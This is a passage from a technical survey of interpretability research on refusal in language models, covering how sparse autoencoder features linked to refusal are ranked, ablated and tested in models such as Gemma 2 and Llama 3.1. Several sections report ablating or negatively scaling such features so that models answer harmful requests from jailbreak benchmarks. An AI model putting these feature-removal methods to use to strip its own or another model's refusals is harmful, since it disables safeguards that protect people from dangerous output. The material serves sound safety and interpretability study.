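shareᵢ = Δᵢ × (dᵢ · difference) / (length of difference)²

In the original example, feature 1 gets 3 × 3.6 / 13.6 ≈ 0.79, feature 2 gets 1 × 2.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.21, and the unused feature gets 0. The shares of all features and the error term always add up to 1. A feature's share measures its contribution to the difference between the two groups, which may differ from its contribution to refusal.

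### Ranking features by cosine similarity

Ranking features by cosine similarity is quick once r is available, because it needs only the decoder directions. It also uses a vector that researchers have already shown to change refusal, whereas an activation difference may reflect anything that distinguishes the two prompt sets.

Yeo and colleagues compared the features from every layer with a refusal direction from a single layer. They think this made the ranking favour features near that layer, which would explain why it worked on Llama but failed on Gemma.

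Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, instead ranked the features of one layer by comparing them with the refusal direction from the same layer. In Gemma 2 9B, they used Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation, to measure how well the ranked features separated refused prompts from answered ones. Features ranked 1 to 50 were more active on refused prompts by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. The average was 0.13 over the top 800 and 0.01 for ranks 2,401 to 3,200, so features far down the list hardly distinguished the two groups.

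Luo and colleagues also calculated how much of the refusal direction lies within the space spanned by the decoder directions closest to it. The closest 400 cover 68% of its length, the closest 800 cover 75%, and the closest 1,600 cover 84%. Because Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, 1,600 random directions would cover about 67% of any vector's length, and 400 would cover about 33%. The selected features' advantage over random directions is therefore much larger for the closest 400 than for the closest 1,600.

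### Why a difference vector should not go through the encoder

Passing the refusal direction through the SAE's encoder and reading off the most active features gives misleading results. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*

The first reason is that a difference between activations does not resemble an activation. For an activation h, the encoder computes wᵢ·h + biasᵢ for each feature before applying its threshold, where wᵢ is a learned vector. All activations share some components regardless of the prompt, and the learned biases offset them. Suppose ordinary activations give wᵢ·h ≈ −90 for some feature and the bias is 90, so the total is close to zero and the feature is usually inactive. In the difference between two activations, the shared −90 cancels, but the encoder still adds 90. The feature then looks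 strongly active, although it is unrelated to either set of prompts.

Mayne and colleagues found this effect in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They encoded steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, and compared the results with those for a vector of zeros. The same two features had the highest values every time. Their values were 89.1 and 35.9 for the zero vector, and 101.8 and 41.4 for the refusal vector. Three of the refusal vector's top five features were also in the zero vector's top five, because the encoder's output came mostly from its own biases.

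Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, but scaling them up does not help because it increases the components that survived the subtraction without restoring those that cancelled.

The second reason is that the weights Δᵢ can be negative, but feature values cannot. Mayne and colleagues encoded the two sides of each refusal prompt pair separately and subtracted the results. Of the 100 features with the largest average differences, 47 had negative differences. These features were more active on the side without refusal, and encoding the difference vector directly would set them to zero. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with answer letters, so the exact count may not carry over to harmful and harmless requests. However, any comparison of two sets can produce negative weights.

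Negative weights can also make unrelated features look active. One of the team's features, from the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), was active only on the negative prompts. Another was rarely active on either positive or negative prompts, but its decoder direction was nearly opposite to the first's (cosine similarity −0.82). Encoding the vector directly gave the first feature a value of zero and activated the second, so a researcher relying on that result would list the wrong concept.

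Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations first and then subtracting, so that the encoder only receives the kind of input it was trained on and the differences can be negative. This gives exactly the weights Δᵢ in the identity above. However, each comparison now includes the reconstruction errors of two activations.

Even with correct weights, a single list of features may not describe what a steering vector does in every context. Adding the vector to an activation may increase one feature or reduce another that points the opposite way, depending on which of them is already active.

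### Rebuilding a vector from a few features

Another option uses the decoder directions without the encoder. For a given vector v, such as the refusal direction, it looks for k features and weights cᵢ that minimise the squared length of v − Σ cᵢdᵢ. Checking every set of k features would take too long, so gradient pursuit, a common approximation, builds the set step by step:

1. Start with v as the remainder.
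2. Add the feature whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the remainder.
3. Adjust the weights of all selected features to fit v better.
4. Subtract the weighted sum from v to get the new remainder, and repeat until there are k features.

For the vector v = (3.6, 0.8), gradient pursuit first selects d₁ with a weight of 3.6, leaving a remainder of (0, 0.8). It then selects d₂ and adjusts the weights to 3 and 1, which are correct. If the dictionary also has a feature with direction (0, 1) that is not active on any of the prompts, gradient pursuit selects it instead of d₂, because its dot product with the remainder is 0.8, compared with 0.64 for d₂. The result, 3.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), fits v perfectly but includes a feature that played no part in producing it. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the features are the right ones, so it helps to check that they are active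 on the prompts.

In Phi-3 Mini, the method passed a version of this check. Gradient pursuit with k = 2 selected two features whose strongest examples concerned refusal, one of them mainly apologies. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the averages ranked the same two features highest. This agreement is encouraging but comes from one model and one refusal vector. In Gemma models, the same approach found no small set of features that reproduced steering for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

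### Estimating a feature's effect with gradients

None of the scores so far measures how a feature affects later layers. Suppose two features always activate equally on harmful prompts, but later layers respond to only one of them. Both will have the same activation differences, firing-rate differences and correlations, but the reply will change only when the feature that later layers respond to is ablated.

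Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. Ordinary prompts show how a model's output varies across the activations they produce. If an edit moves an activation in a direction in which those activations didn't vary, the recorded activations and outputs generally can't determine the size of the edit's effect, or even its sign. More prompts help only if they produce variation in that direction.

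The gradient of an output with respect to zᵢ estimates how much the output changes when zᵢ changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all features. Guo and colleagues compared gradient estimates with predictions from a linear fit of output to activation in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the linear fit.

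The linear fit did poorly partly because it used only the last token position, where many of the selected features were never active, and the team counted a prediction of zero as wrong. This matters for refusal research because a score that covers only the token before the reply, such as the firing-rate difference, will miss a harm feature that is active only on the word "bomb".

The tasks in this study had short, fixed answers, such as capital cities and sums, and none involved refusal. Gradient estimates are also most accurate for small changes. When the team steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the estimates were badly off for most features. Gradient scores may therefore poorly predict the effects of the strong edits researchers often use to change refusal.

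### Attribution near the refusal direction

Yeo and colleagues adapted gradient scores to refusal. Their starting point is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measures the change in output. For example, one prompt asks how to build a bomb and the other how to make a cake. The refusal begins with "I" and the helpful reply with "Here", so a simple measure of the output is:

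m = P(first token of the helpful reply) − P(first token of the refusal)

Patching thousands of features one at a time would be slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

effectᵢ ≈ (gradient of m with respect to zᵢ) × (replacement zᵢ − original zᵢ)

If a feature has a value of 4 on the harmful prompt and 0 in the replacement, and the gradient is −0.05, then replacing the feature's value would move m by an estimated −0.05 × (0 − 4) = 0.2 towards a helpful reply. The team averaged the gradient over ten points between the original and replacement activations, because a gradient at a single point can be misleading when the output does not change linearly.

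Patching normally needs two prompts of the same length so that their tokens line up. To avoid this restriction, Yeo and colleagues ran the same harmful prompt a second time with the refusal direction projected out and took the replacement values from that run.

Attribution patching alone often selected the wrong features. Because m depends on only two tokens, any feature that affects the choice between them gets a high score, whether or not it relates to refusal. In Gemma, the top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax. The team therefore first kept only the few features in each layer with the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction, then ranked these by attribution, averaged over the prompt's tokens. They filtered layer by layer to include earlier features that lead to refusal but don't closely resemble the refusal direction. The ranking can produce a separate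 list for each prompt or, after averaging over prompts, one list for a whole dataset.

Combining attribution with the cosine filter corrects some faults of each. Attribution removes features that point along r but are inactive, since their values do not change between the two runs. The cosine filter removes features that affect the first token for unrelated reasons. But the combined method uses the refusal direction twice, in the filter and in the replacement activations, so it is unlikely to find features involved in any refusal mechanism that this direction does not capture. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter depends on the quality of the direction and may omit relevant features.

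They also selected features on the same prompts they used to compare methods. This suits their aim of explaining particular refusals but does not show that the features would work on new prompts.

### Separating harm from refusal

Most of these methods pick up harm along with refusal, as the difference-in-means direction does, and no formula can separate the two afterwards. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction hardly helps, since the features that Yeo and colleagues later sorted into a refusal group averaged 0.23 and those they sorted into a harm group averaged 0.19.

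Choosing better prompts can help separate features for refusal from features for harm. Luo and colleagues built their refusal direction from harmful prompts only, subtracting the mean for those that the model answered from the mean for those that it refused. Both groups are harmful, so features for harm in general should largely cancel. But the answered prompts are often the disguised ones, so the comparison may pick up features for role play or hypothetical framing. Comparing refused and answered harmless prompts may instead pick up features for alarming words, which wrongly refused prompts tend to contain. A feature that scores well in both comparisons is a stronger candidate, because neither disguise nor alarming words would easily explain both results.

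Yeo and colleagues instead selected features separately for seven categories of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, from the CatQA dataset. They put the features selected in every category in a refusal group, with 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama, and the rest in a harm group. This removes topic features effectively, because a feature for fraud should not appear under physical harm. It is less effective at removing general harm features, because a feature that responds to any harmful request would appear in all seven categories. Some features in the harm group, with labels such as "violence" and "consequences", also appeared in several categories.

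Joad and colleagues measured features just before the reply, but many of those with large differences in firing rate have labels that describe the request. Either the model still represents the request at that point, or the labels don't capture how the features affect the reply. Selection scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so testing them requires changing the features and observing the replies.

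The table shows which kinds of feature each method is likely to find. The entries are judgments based on what each method compares and on the examples above.

| Method | What it needs | Topic | Harm | Refusal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in one refusal | One prompt and the model's refusal | Often, from that prompt | Sometimes | Often |
| Activation difference, maximum over the prompt | Harmful and harmless prompts | Often | Often | Rarely |
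| Activation difference at the last formatting tokens | Harmful and harmless prompts | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Firing-rate difference before the reply | Prompts sorted by type and outcome | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Correlation with refusal | Enough natural refusals and answers | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
| Cosine similarity | A refusal direction | Sometimes | Often | Often |
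| Sparse decomposition | A refusal direction | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Attribution alone | Gradients and two first tokens | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often, with unrelated first-word features |
| Attribution near the refusal direction | Gradients and a refusal direction | Sometimes | Often | Often |

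## Testing whether a feature causes refusal

A high selection score only makes a feature a candidate. A candidate counts as a refusal feature if changing it reliably changes whether the model refuses, and many high-scoring features fail that test.

### Why an active feature may do nothing

A feature's activity on harmful instructions is a poor guide to whether it causes refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) adapted the filter that O'Brien and colleagues had used on Phi-3 Mini. For each of 861 harmful instructions, they ablated every feature that was active on at least a minimum number of tokens. Even with the best minimum, only 10% of the replies from Gemma 2 2B and 7% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were harmful. Llama appears to have complied with 71 of the instructions (about 8%) without any ablation, so ablating these features did not make it more compliant.

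A feature can detect something that has little influence on the reply. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. To tell them apart, they list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would most favour if applied directly to the model's output. A feature has a high input score if it activates on those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it makes one of them much more likely.

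One Gemma feature activated on the word "primary". Moderate amplification had no visible effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature did not activate on words for hair, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. In samples of 100 features per layer from Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input features like the first dominated the first half of the network, and output features like the second dominated the last third. Few features scored highly on both the input and output measures.

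Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, but the most effective refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B also come from middle layers. A feature there could lead to a refusal by activating features in later layers, without directly favouring "sorry" or "cannot". A low output score is therefore a weak reason to discard a candidate refusal feature.

Scores that link a feature's activity to behaviour can fail in the same way. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ablated the feature with the strongest statistical association with the answer, but the probability of "Turkish" barely changed. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The team picked this example after seeing the results, but on new prompts, features selected with gradients also had larger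 ablation effects on average than features selected by correlation or similar statistics.

Features that match a direction but never activate complicate testing as well as ranking. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model with known features to point out that a good match does not show what an intervention would do. Ablating a feature that never activates changes nothing, but forcing it to activate could have a large effect.

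### Removing a feature and raising it

The necessity test removes a feature on harmful prompts, and the sufficiency test raises it on harmless ones:

necessity effect = refusal rate without the edit − refusal rate with the feature removed

sufficiency effect = refusal rate with the feature raised − refusal rate without the edit

A large necessity effect means refusals of these prompts depend on the feature. A large sufficiency effect means the feature can produce refusals without a harmful request, at least when set to the chosen value.

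The strength of the edit affects what the result means. In their necessity tests, Yeo and colleagues multiplied the selected activations by a negative number instead of setting them to zero. In the earlier toy example, ablating feature B lowered the component along r from 2.6 to 1.6. Multiplying B's activation by −2 would lower it to −0.4, because the edit would subtract B's contribution of 1.0 three times. If refusal falls after such an edit, the features can control refusal. But the edit also pushes the model away from refusal, which could reduce refusal even if the features normally contribute very little to it.

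Sufficiency tests have a similar weakness. A clamped feature may take a value it never reaches on real text, so the result shows what its decoder direction can do but may reveal little about ordinary refusals. An average over many prompts can also hide differences in the feature's effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that a feature can make a coherent contribution without pushing the output the same way in every context. Results for separate groups of prompts are therefore more informative than a single average.

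### Random features, new prompts and coherent replies

Any edit disturbs a model, so researchers need to compare their chosen features with random ones. For a fair comparison, the random features must be active on the same prompts, and ablating them should ideally remove a similar amount from the activation. Matching only the number of features is not enough. The Phi-3 Mini SAE uses 32 of its 24,576 features at each token, so a random set of 20 would contain an active feature at only about one token in 38. Ablating that set would change almost nothing, and nearly any set of active features would look important by comparison.

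Prakash and colleagues met the first of these conditions by drawing an equal number of random active features for each prompt. Ablating these random features produced no harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma, so the number of features alone is unlikely to explain the much larger effects of their selected features.

The test also needs prompts that were not used to select the features. Suppose that ablating any one of 100 features moves ten borderline replies out of 100, each at random towards or away from refusal. The net change for one feature would typically be about 3 percentage points, but the largest fall in refusal among the 100 features would be about 8 points. Ablating the feature with that largest fall would seem to reduce refusal on these prompts but would have no average effect on new ones.

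Finally, the replies have to remain coherent. When Yeo and colleagues edited Llama very strongly, a request for places that handle stolen cars produced a repetitive list of used-car auctions. Besides running accuracy tests, researchers can detect this kind of damage by measuring the loss on ordinary text and reading a sample of the replies.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) combined these checks in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a study of truthfulness, which is easier to score than refusal because the model answers only "True" or "False". They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, then ranked its features by alignment with a probe (a linear classifier trained on the activations) and, separately, by the gradient of the answer. Only 11% to 14% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

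Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False". The order held across five random seeds and on statements that the team had not used for ranking, where the rates were 12%, 9% and 1%. Ablating the random features hardly changed the model's output probabilities, so most of them were probably inactive. The probe-only features may therefore have flipped more answers than the random ones partly because they were active.

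In one of the team's tests, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not improve. The shared features controlled the answer without making the model more honest. Features linked to refusal need a similar check, because a feature may control whether the reply opens with "I" without affecting whether the rest of the reply refuses the request.

### A comparison of selection methods

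Yeo and colleagues compared four ways of choosing features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They changed the same number of features under each method and counted harmful replies to 100 prompts each from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench.

Using attribution to select among features near the refusal direction worked best overall. Attribution alone did poorly, and cosine similarity alone worked only on Llama. When the features were then set to positive values on 100 harmless instructions, the combined method induced refusals in both models, while cosine similarity again did poorly on Gemma.

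The table shows the side effects of the edits that weakened refusal. Loss is measured on the model's own replies to ordinary instructions, and ARC is a multiple-choice science test.

| Selection method | Loss, Gemma | Loss, Llama | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama | ARC, Gemma | ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.291 | 0.145 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.321 | 0.215 | 57.6% | 84.3% | 72.1% | 77.8% |
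| Activation difference | 1.012 | 0.251 | 23.2% | 82.8% | 63.1% | 78.9% |
| Attribution alone | 0.353 | 0.219 | 60.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Attribution near the refusal direction | 0.310 | 0.224 | 60.1% | 84.2% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

Activation difference cut Gemma's GSM8K score by 39 points, so its effect on refusal in that model is hard to interpret. Yeo and colleagues report that the combined method had the smallest drop in accuracy everywhere except on ARC in Llama, but in their own figures attribution alone did better in three of the four comparisons. That may not be an advantage, because attribution alone also had much less effect on refusal. In Llama, all four methods raised the loss by about half or more, while removing the refusal direction raised it only to 0.150.

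The refusal direction and the features both came from the test prompts, but the team used separate prompts to set the number of features and the strength of the edit. The results therefore support the claim that changing a short list of features can change the model's reply to many of the test prompts. They also suggest that the combined method finds such lists more reliably than the other methods.

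Selecting features on the test prompts helps attribution more than cosine similarity, because attribution can produce a different list for each prompt while cosine similarity always gives the same one. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, but it can't fully explain the combined method's success, since attribution alone has the same advantage and did poorly.

Yeo and colleagues argue that the features are useful beyond the test prompts, citing a classifier they trained on refusal features from plainly worded prompts. On a test set that included disguised harmful prompts, it averaged 0.86 in Gemma, compared with 0.68 for a classifier that used the full activation. This suggests that the features carry information about new prompts, but a classifier can't show that changing the features would change the replies.

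### Critical features that were silent

Prakash and colleagues searched the same two models for features that, when ablated together, turn refusals into harmful replies. They judged 110 features critical in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. When they ablated the features selected for each prompt, Llama gave harmful replies to about 70% of the 861 instructions and Gemma to 33%.

The team then checked whether these features were active on the prompts where they supposedly mattered. In Llama, 77 of the 110 were inactive, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. When the team left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of harmful replies fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, although leaving them out should have made no difference.

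The silent features must therefore have become active during the ablation runs. Prakash and colleagues infer that these features switch on when others are removed and take over part of their function, which researchers call the hydra effect. The team considers this "the only plausible explanation", but the features might instead have activated during the model's reply, because the check covered only the prompt. A model also processes every token it generates, so a feature that is silent on the prompt might activate on the words "I cannot". If the ablation continued during the reply, removing that feature could stop the refusal from developing.

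A follow-up experiment partly supports the team's explanation. They ablated only the active features and recorded which silent ones switched on. In Llama, 74% of these became active on formatting tokens, about 97% of them on the marker that opens every text. In Gemma, the newly active features were spread over a range of tokens, most commonly the opening marker, at 16%. The opening marker comes before any generated text, so at least some silent features switch on when others are removed.

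It is less clear that these features are backups for refusal. In these models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at the opening marker are the same for every prompt. A feature that switches on there cannot be responding to a harmful request. It could still affect refusal, because later positions take in information from the marker. But the marker's activations are abnormally large, and changing them may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to refusal. Yeo and colleagues excluded the marker from their analysis.

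The follow-up also filtered its prompts oddly. As the team describes it, they kept only the prompts on which ablating the silent features alone had an effect. If those features switch on only when others are removed, ablating them alone should do nothing, so the filter seems to select the cases that best fit the alternative, in which the features activate during the reply.

Both explanations may be right for different features. The first token of the reply can help separate them, because the model computes the probabilities for that token before writing anything. If leaving out the silent features changes those probabilities, the features must have switched on while the model was reading the prompt. Ablating them only during the reply would test whether they switch on while the model is writing.

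The team also tested whether the silent features were sufficient to cause refusal by raising them on the opening marker of harmless requests. At one value, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at a higher one it declined to answer. Llama never clearly refused, but produced broken text that used "no" repeatedly. The test didn't include random features for comparison, so the Llama result could simply reflect damage to the model's ability to produce text.

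Damage to the model is a concern in the ablation tests too. Ablating the selected features raised Llama's loss on the Pile from 2.46 to 3.35, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by almost 60%. Gemma's loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. The features removed from Llama evidently affect much more than refusal, although the harmful replies are probably genuine because the team's judge does not count nonsense as harmful.

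### What redundancy does to single-feature tests

A feature that causes refusal can still fail a necessity test because of redundancy. The table shows three arrangements of two features, A and B. The middle columns are for a harmful prompt that the model normally refuses, and the last column is for a harmless prompt.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Raise A on a harmless prompt |
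|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| B switches on only when A is removed | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Refusal needs both features | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |

A researcher who removed one feature at a time would wrongly dismiss both A and B in the first two arrangements. The sufficiency test would identify A in those two arrangements but miss it in the third. When B is a silent backup, its activation is zero on every unedited prompt, so activation-based scores would never select it.

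Feature splitting can produce a simpler kind of redundancy, in which several features do nearly the same thing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features with decoder directions close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and that choosing only those with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to select among them. Ablating one of these features would leave its neighbours in place.

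Testing features in groups helps, but a larger group does not always have a larger effect. In the truthfulness study, Tiwari and colleagues found that the share of flipped answers peaked at about 96 shared features and then fell, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way. An effect from a group also doesn't show that every feature in it contributes.

How replaceable a feature appears also depends on the dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, so they knew what each ablation should affect. Removing one significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers across several models and dictionaries. With Llama Scope, however, the word's rank among possible next tokens recovered to within twice its original value 96% to 98% of the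 time, while Gemma Scope features were harder to replace. Both refusal studies used Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama, so apparent differences between the models may partly come from their dictionaries.

### Labels about punctuation and code

Many of the features that Prakash and colleagues judged critical have labels that seem irrelevant to refusal. They report that most labels in both models concern punctuation or programming, but they place only 26 of the 110 Llama features in those two groups (22 in punctuation and 4 in programming). Another 7 have labels about harm, violence or safety, 7 have labels about sexual themes, and 59 are in a miscellaneous group.

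One possible reason is that the example texts used to label features are mostly ordinary documents with few refusals. Refusal features tend to activate most strongly on chat formatting tokens, and the closest thing to those tokens in the example texts may be punctuation, line breaks or code. A feature that helps produce refusals in a chat could therefore still get a label about syntax.

The labels may instead be correct. If some of the ablated features do handle grammar or formatting, removing them could weaken refusal by disrupting how the model reads the prompt. The large rise in Llama's loss fits this explanation. Relabelling the features from conversations and testing each group separately on harmless prompts would help distinguish the two possibilities.

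A human study gave little support to the labels, but its measure of accuracy was weak. Three annotators read the labels and top examples of 70 Llama features and chose the kinds of harm each feature concerned. Their choices matched the categories of prompt on which the features were active with an accuracy of only 13.42%. However, of 23 randomly chosen features that were active on at least one of the five categories, 15 were active on all five. Activity on a category is therefore weak evidence that a feature concerns that kind of harm, so the low accuracy does not show that the annotators or the labels were wrong.

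### A checklist for claims about refusal features

- **Both directions:** Did refusal fall when the researchers removed the feature, and appear on harmless prompts when they raised it? A result in only one direction supports a narrower claim.
- **Strength:** Did the edit keep the feature within its normal range? Negative or extreme values show what an edit can do, and may not reflect how the model normally refuses.
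- **Random controls:** Were the random features active on the same prompts, and was the edit of similar size?
- **New prompts:** Did the researchers choose the features, the refusal direction and the strength of the edit without using the test prompts?
- **Whole replies:** Did they judge complete replies, or only the probability of the first token?
- **Coherence:** Did accuracy and loss on ordinary text stay close to normal, and how did the judge treat nonsense?
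- **Redundancy:** If removing the feature had no effect, did they also remove it together with similar features and possible backups?
- **Position:** Was the feature active on the request, the formatting tokens, the opening marker or the reply? Activity at the opening marker cannot reflect the content of the request.
- **Labels:** Would the claim still stand if the feature had no label?
- **Other dictionaries:** Did the researchers find a feature with a similar effect in another SAE for the same model?

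## How harmful content leads to refusal inside the model

A feature that causes refusal could act at any point between the user's prompt and the model's reply. Finding that point would help explain mistaken refusals, because the model might represent a harmless request as harmful, or might represent it correctly and still refuse.

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, describe the path from harmful content to refusal in three stages. The early and middle layers compute whether to refuse. The middle layers write the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads it across token positions. When the component along that direction is strong, the later layers produce the text of a refusal. For example, when someone asks how to make a bomb, harm features activate on "bomb", refusal features activate on the formatting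 tokens after the request, and the model becomes more likely to open with a phrase such as "I cannot". Earlier work on the refusal direction mainly concerned the second stage, which left the first and third poorly understood.

### Early features that push towards refusal

Lee and colleagues studied the first stage in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They measured refusal as the component along the refusal direction at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt. They then computed the gradient of this component with respect to the activations at layer 5 and compared it with each feature's decoder direction:

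scoreᵢ = Σₜ gₜ · dᵢ

Here gₜ is the gradient at token t. The score estimates how much adding one unit of the feature's direction at every token of the prompt would raise the refusal component. If a feature scored 0.3, adding it with an activation of 20 would raise the component by an estimated 6.

Unlike attribution patching, this score does not depend on activations, so a feature that is inactive on the prompt can score highly. The method finds concepts that would make the model refuse a given prompt, which may differ from the concepts that cause its actual refusals.

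The team wrote three prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, and Gemma answered all three. They suspected that gradients would be less informative on prompts the model already refuses, because the refusal component might have little room to rise. The table lists some of the highest-scoring features and what happened when the team added one of them.

| Prompt asks about | High-scoring features | Reply after adding one feature |
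|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | With "sexual content", Gemma declined to write sexually explicit material |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | With "infectious disease", it declined because of a "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, hiding, fakes | With "scams", it declined to explain how to scam people |

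They usually added each feature at about its highest recorded activation, and only on the prompt tokens. The edit could therefore change how Gemma processed the request but did not act directly on the reply. The "apocalypse" feature had to be added more strongly, and even then the reply was mostly an argument that the experiment could not cause a global pandemic. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal component. The lowest-scoring features for the hugging prompt concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures, which suggests that harmless interpretations of a prompt can make refusal less likely.

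Adding the refusal direction itself also made Gemma refuse, but with less specific reasons. On the payment prompt, Gemma refused to help, even though it explained that asking for money in exchange for a service is legitimate.

A commenter on the post objected that a model may start refusing first and invent the justification afterwards, so its stated reasons are only circumstantial evidence. This is a fair objection, since adding a "scam" feature could make Gemma write about scams regardless of what caused the refusal. However, the gradients and the refusals themselves don't depend on the stated reasons. A larger limitation is that Lee and colleagues chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the prompts to suit the method, so the results can't show how often refusals begin this way.

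### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues tested whether harm features act through refusal features. They used the refusal group (features shared by all seven categories of harmful request) and the harm group from their earlier search. The harm features tend to respond to particular words; for example, one with a label about risky behaviour activates on "overdosing".

The first experiment changed either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other group at its original values. Changing the refusal features weakened refusal much more, even when the harm features came from the same category as the test prompts. In Llama, changing the harm features had little effect. The harm features could be irrelevant, or they could work by switching on refusal features, which this experiment prevented by holding the refusal features fixed.

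The second experiment left the route open. The team multiplied the harm features by a negative number and measured the refusal features on the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt:

suppression = (refusal activity before − refusal activity after) / refusal activity before

If the edit lowered the refusal features' activity from 10 to 5.2, the suppression would be 0.48. As a control, the team edited 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

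| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features | Fall in probability of "I", random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The larger control set partly makes up for some random features being inactive, but it does not guarantee an edit of similar size. In Llama, the random features produced more than a third as much suppression as the harm features, so part of the harm features' effect may come from disturbing the model in general.

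Another explanation is that the harm and refusal features overlap. Yeo and colleagues selected both from features near the refusal direction, so multiplying a harm feature by a negative number also subtracts something along that direction. This could weaken the refusal features even if the harm features do not normally activate them. Editing the harm features only on the words of the request would be a cleaner test, because any effect on the formatting tokens would then have to pass through attention.

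Some features in the harm group concern legal terms or consequences, so the team suggests, but did not test, that the path may have more steps, from harm to legality to consequences to refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reached a similar picture without an SAE. They compared two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last formatting token after it, in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which average a new activation h resembled more:

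s = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

On the last token of the instruction, activations for harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered mostly resembled those of the harmful group, and activations for harmless instructions that it wrongly refused mostly resembled those of the harmless group. On the last formatting token, activations instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers. A wrongly refused instruction can therefore produce activations typical of harmless instructions on its last token and still lead to a refusal a few tokens later.

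Deleting the formatting tokens also reduced refusals of harmful instructions, from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. This is weaker evidence that refusal develops at those tokens, because an unfamiliar format could disrupt a chat model for other reasons. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar fall in their models and attributed it to the format. The models also still refused most of the instructions they had refused before, so these tokens seem to strengthen refusal without being essential to it.

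Zhao and colleagues next computed a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions raised the refusal rate to 94% at the best layer, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

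Both directions can cause refusals, so the team needed a task where their effects would differ. After each instruction, they added a question about whether it could cause harm and asked the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while subtracting it from harmful ones moved the answer towards "No". A direction that only triggered refusals would not make the model say "Certainly", so these results are good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges the request.

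The refusal direction did not reverse the judgment in this way. On harmless instructions, adding it usually left the answer as "No", but this is ambiguous because "No" is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. Subtracting it on the same instructions tended to produce "Certainly". Removing a refusal signal should not make a harmless request seem harmful, so this result suggests that the direction mainly affects whether the model uses agreeing or declining words.

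The harmfulness direction differs between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is similar across them. This fits the SAE results, in which harm features and refusal features are separate.

### Disguised harmful prompts

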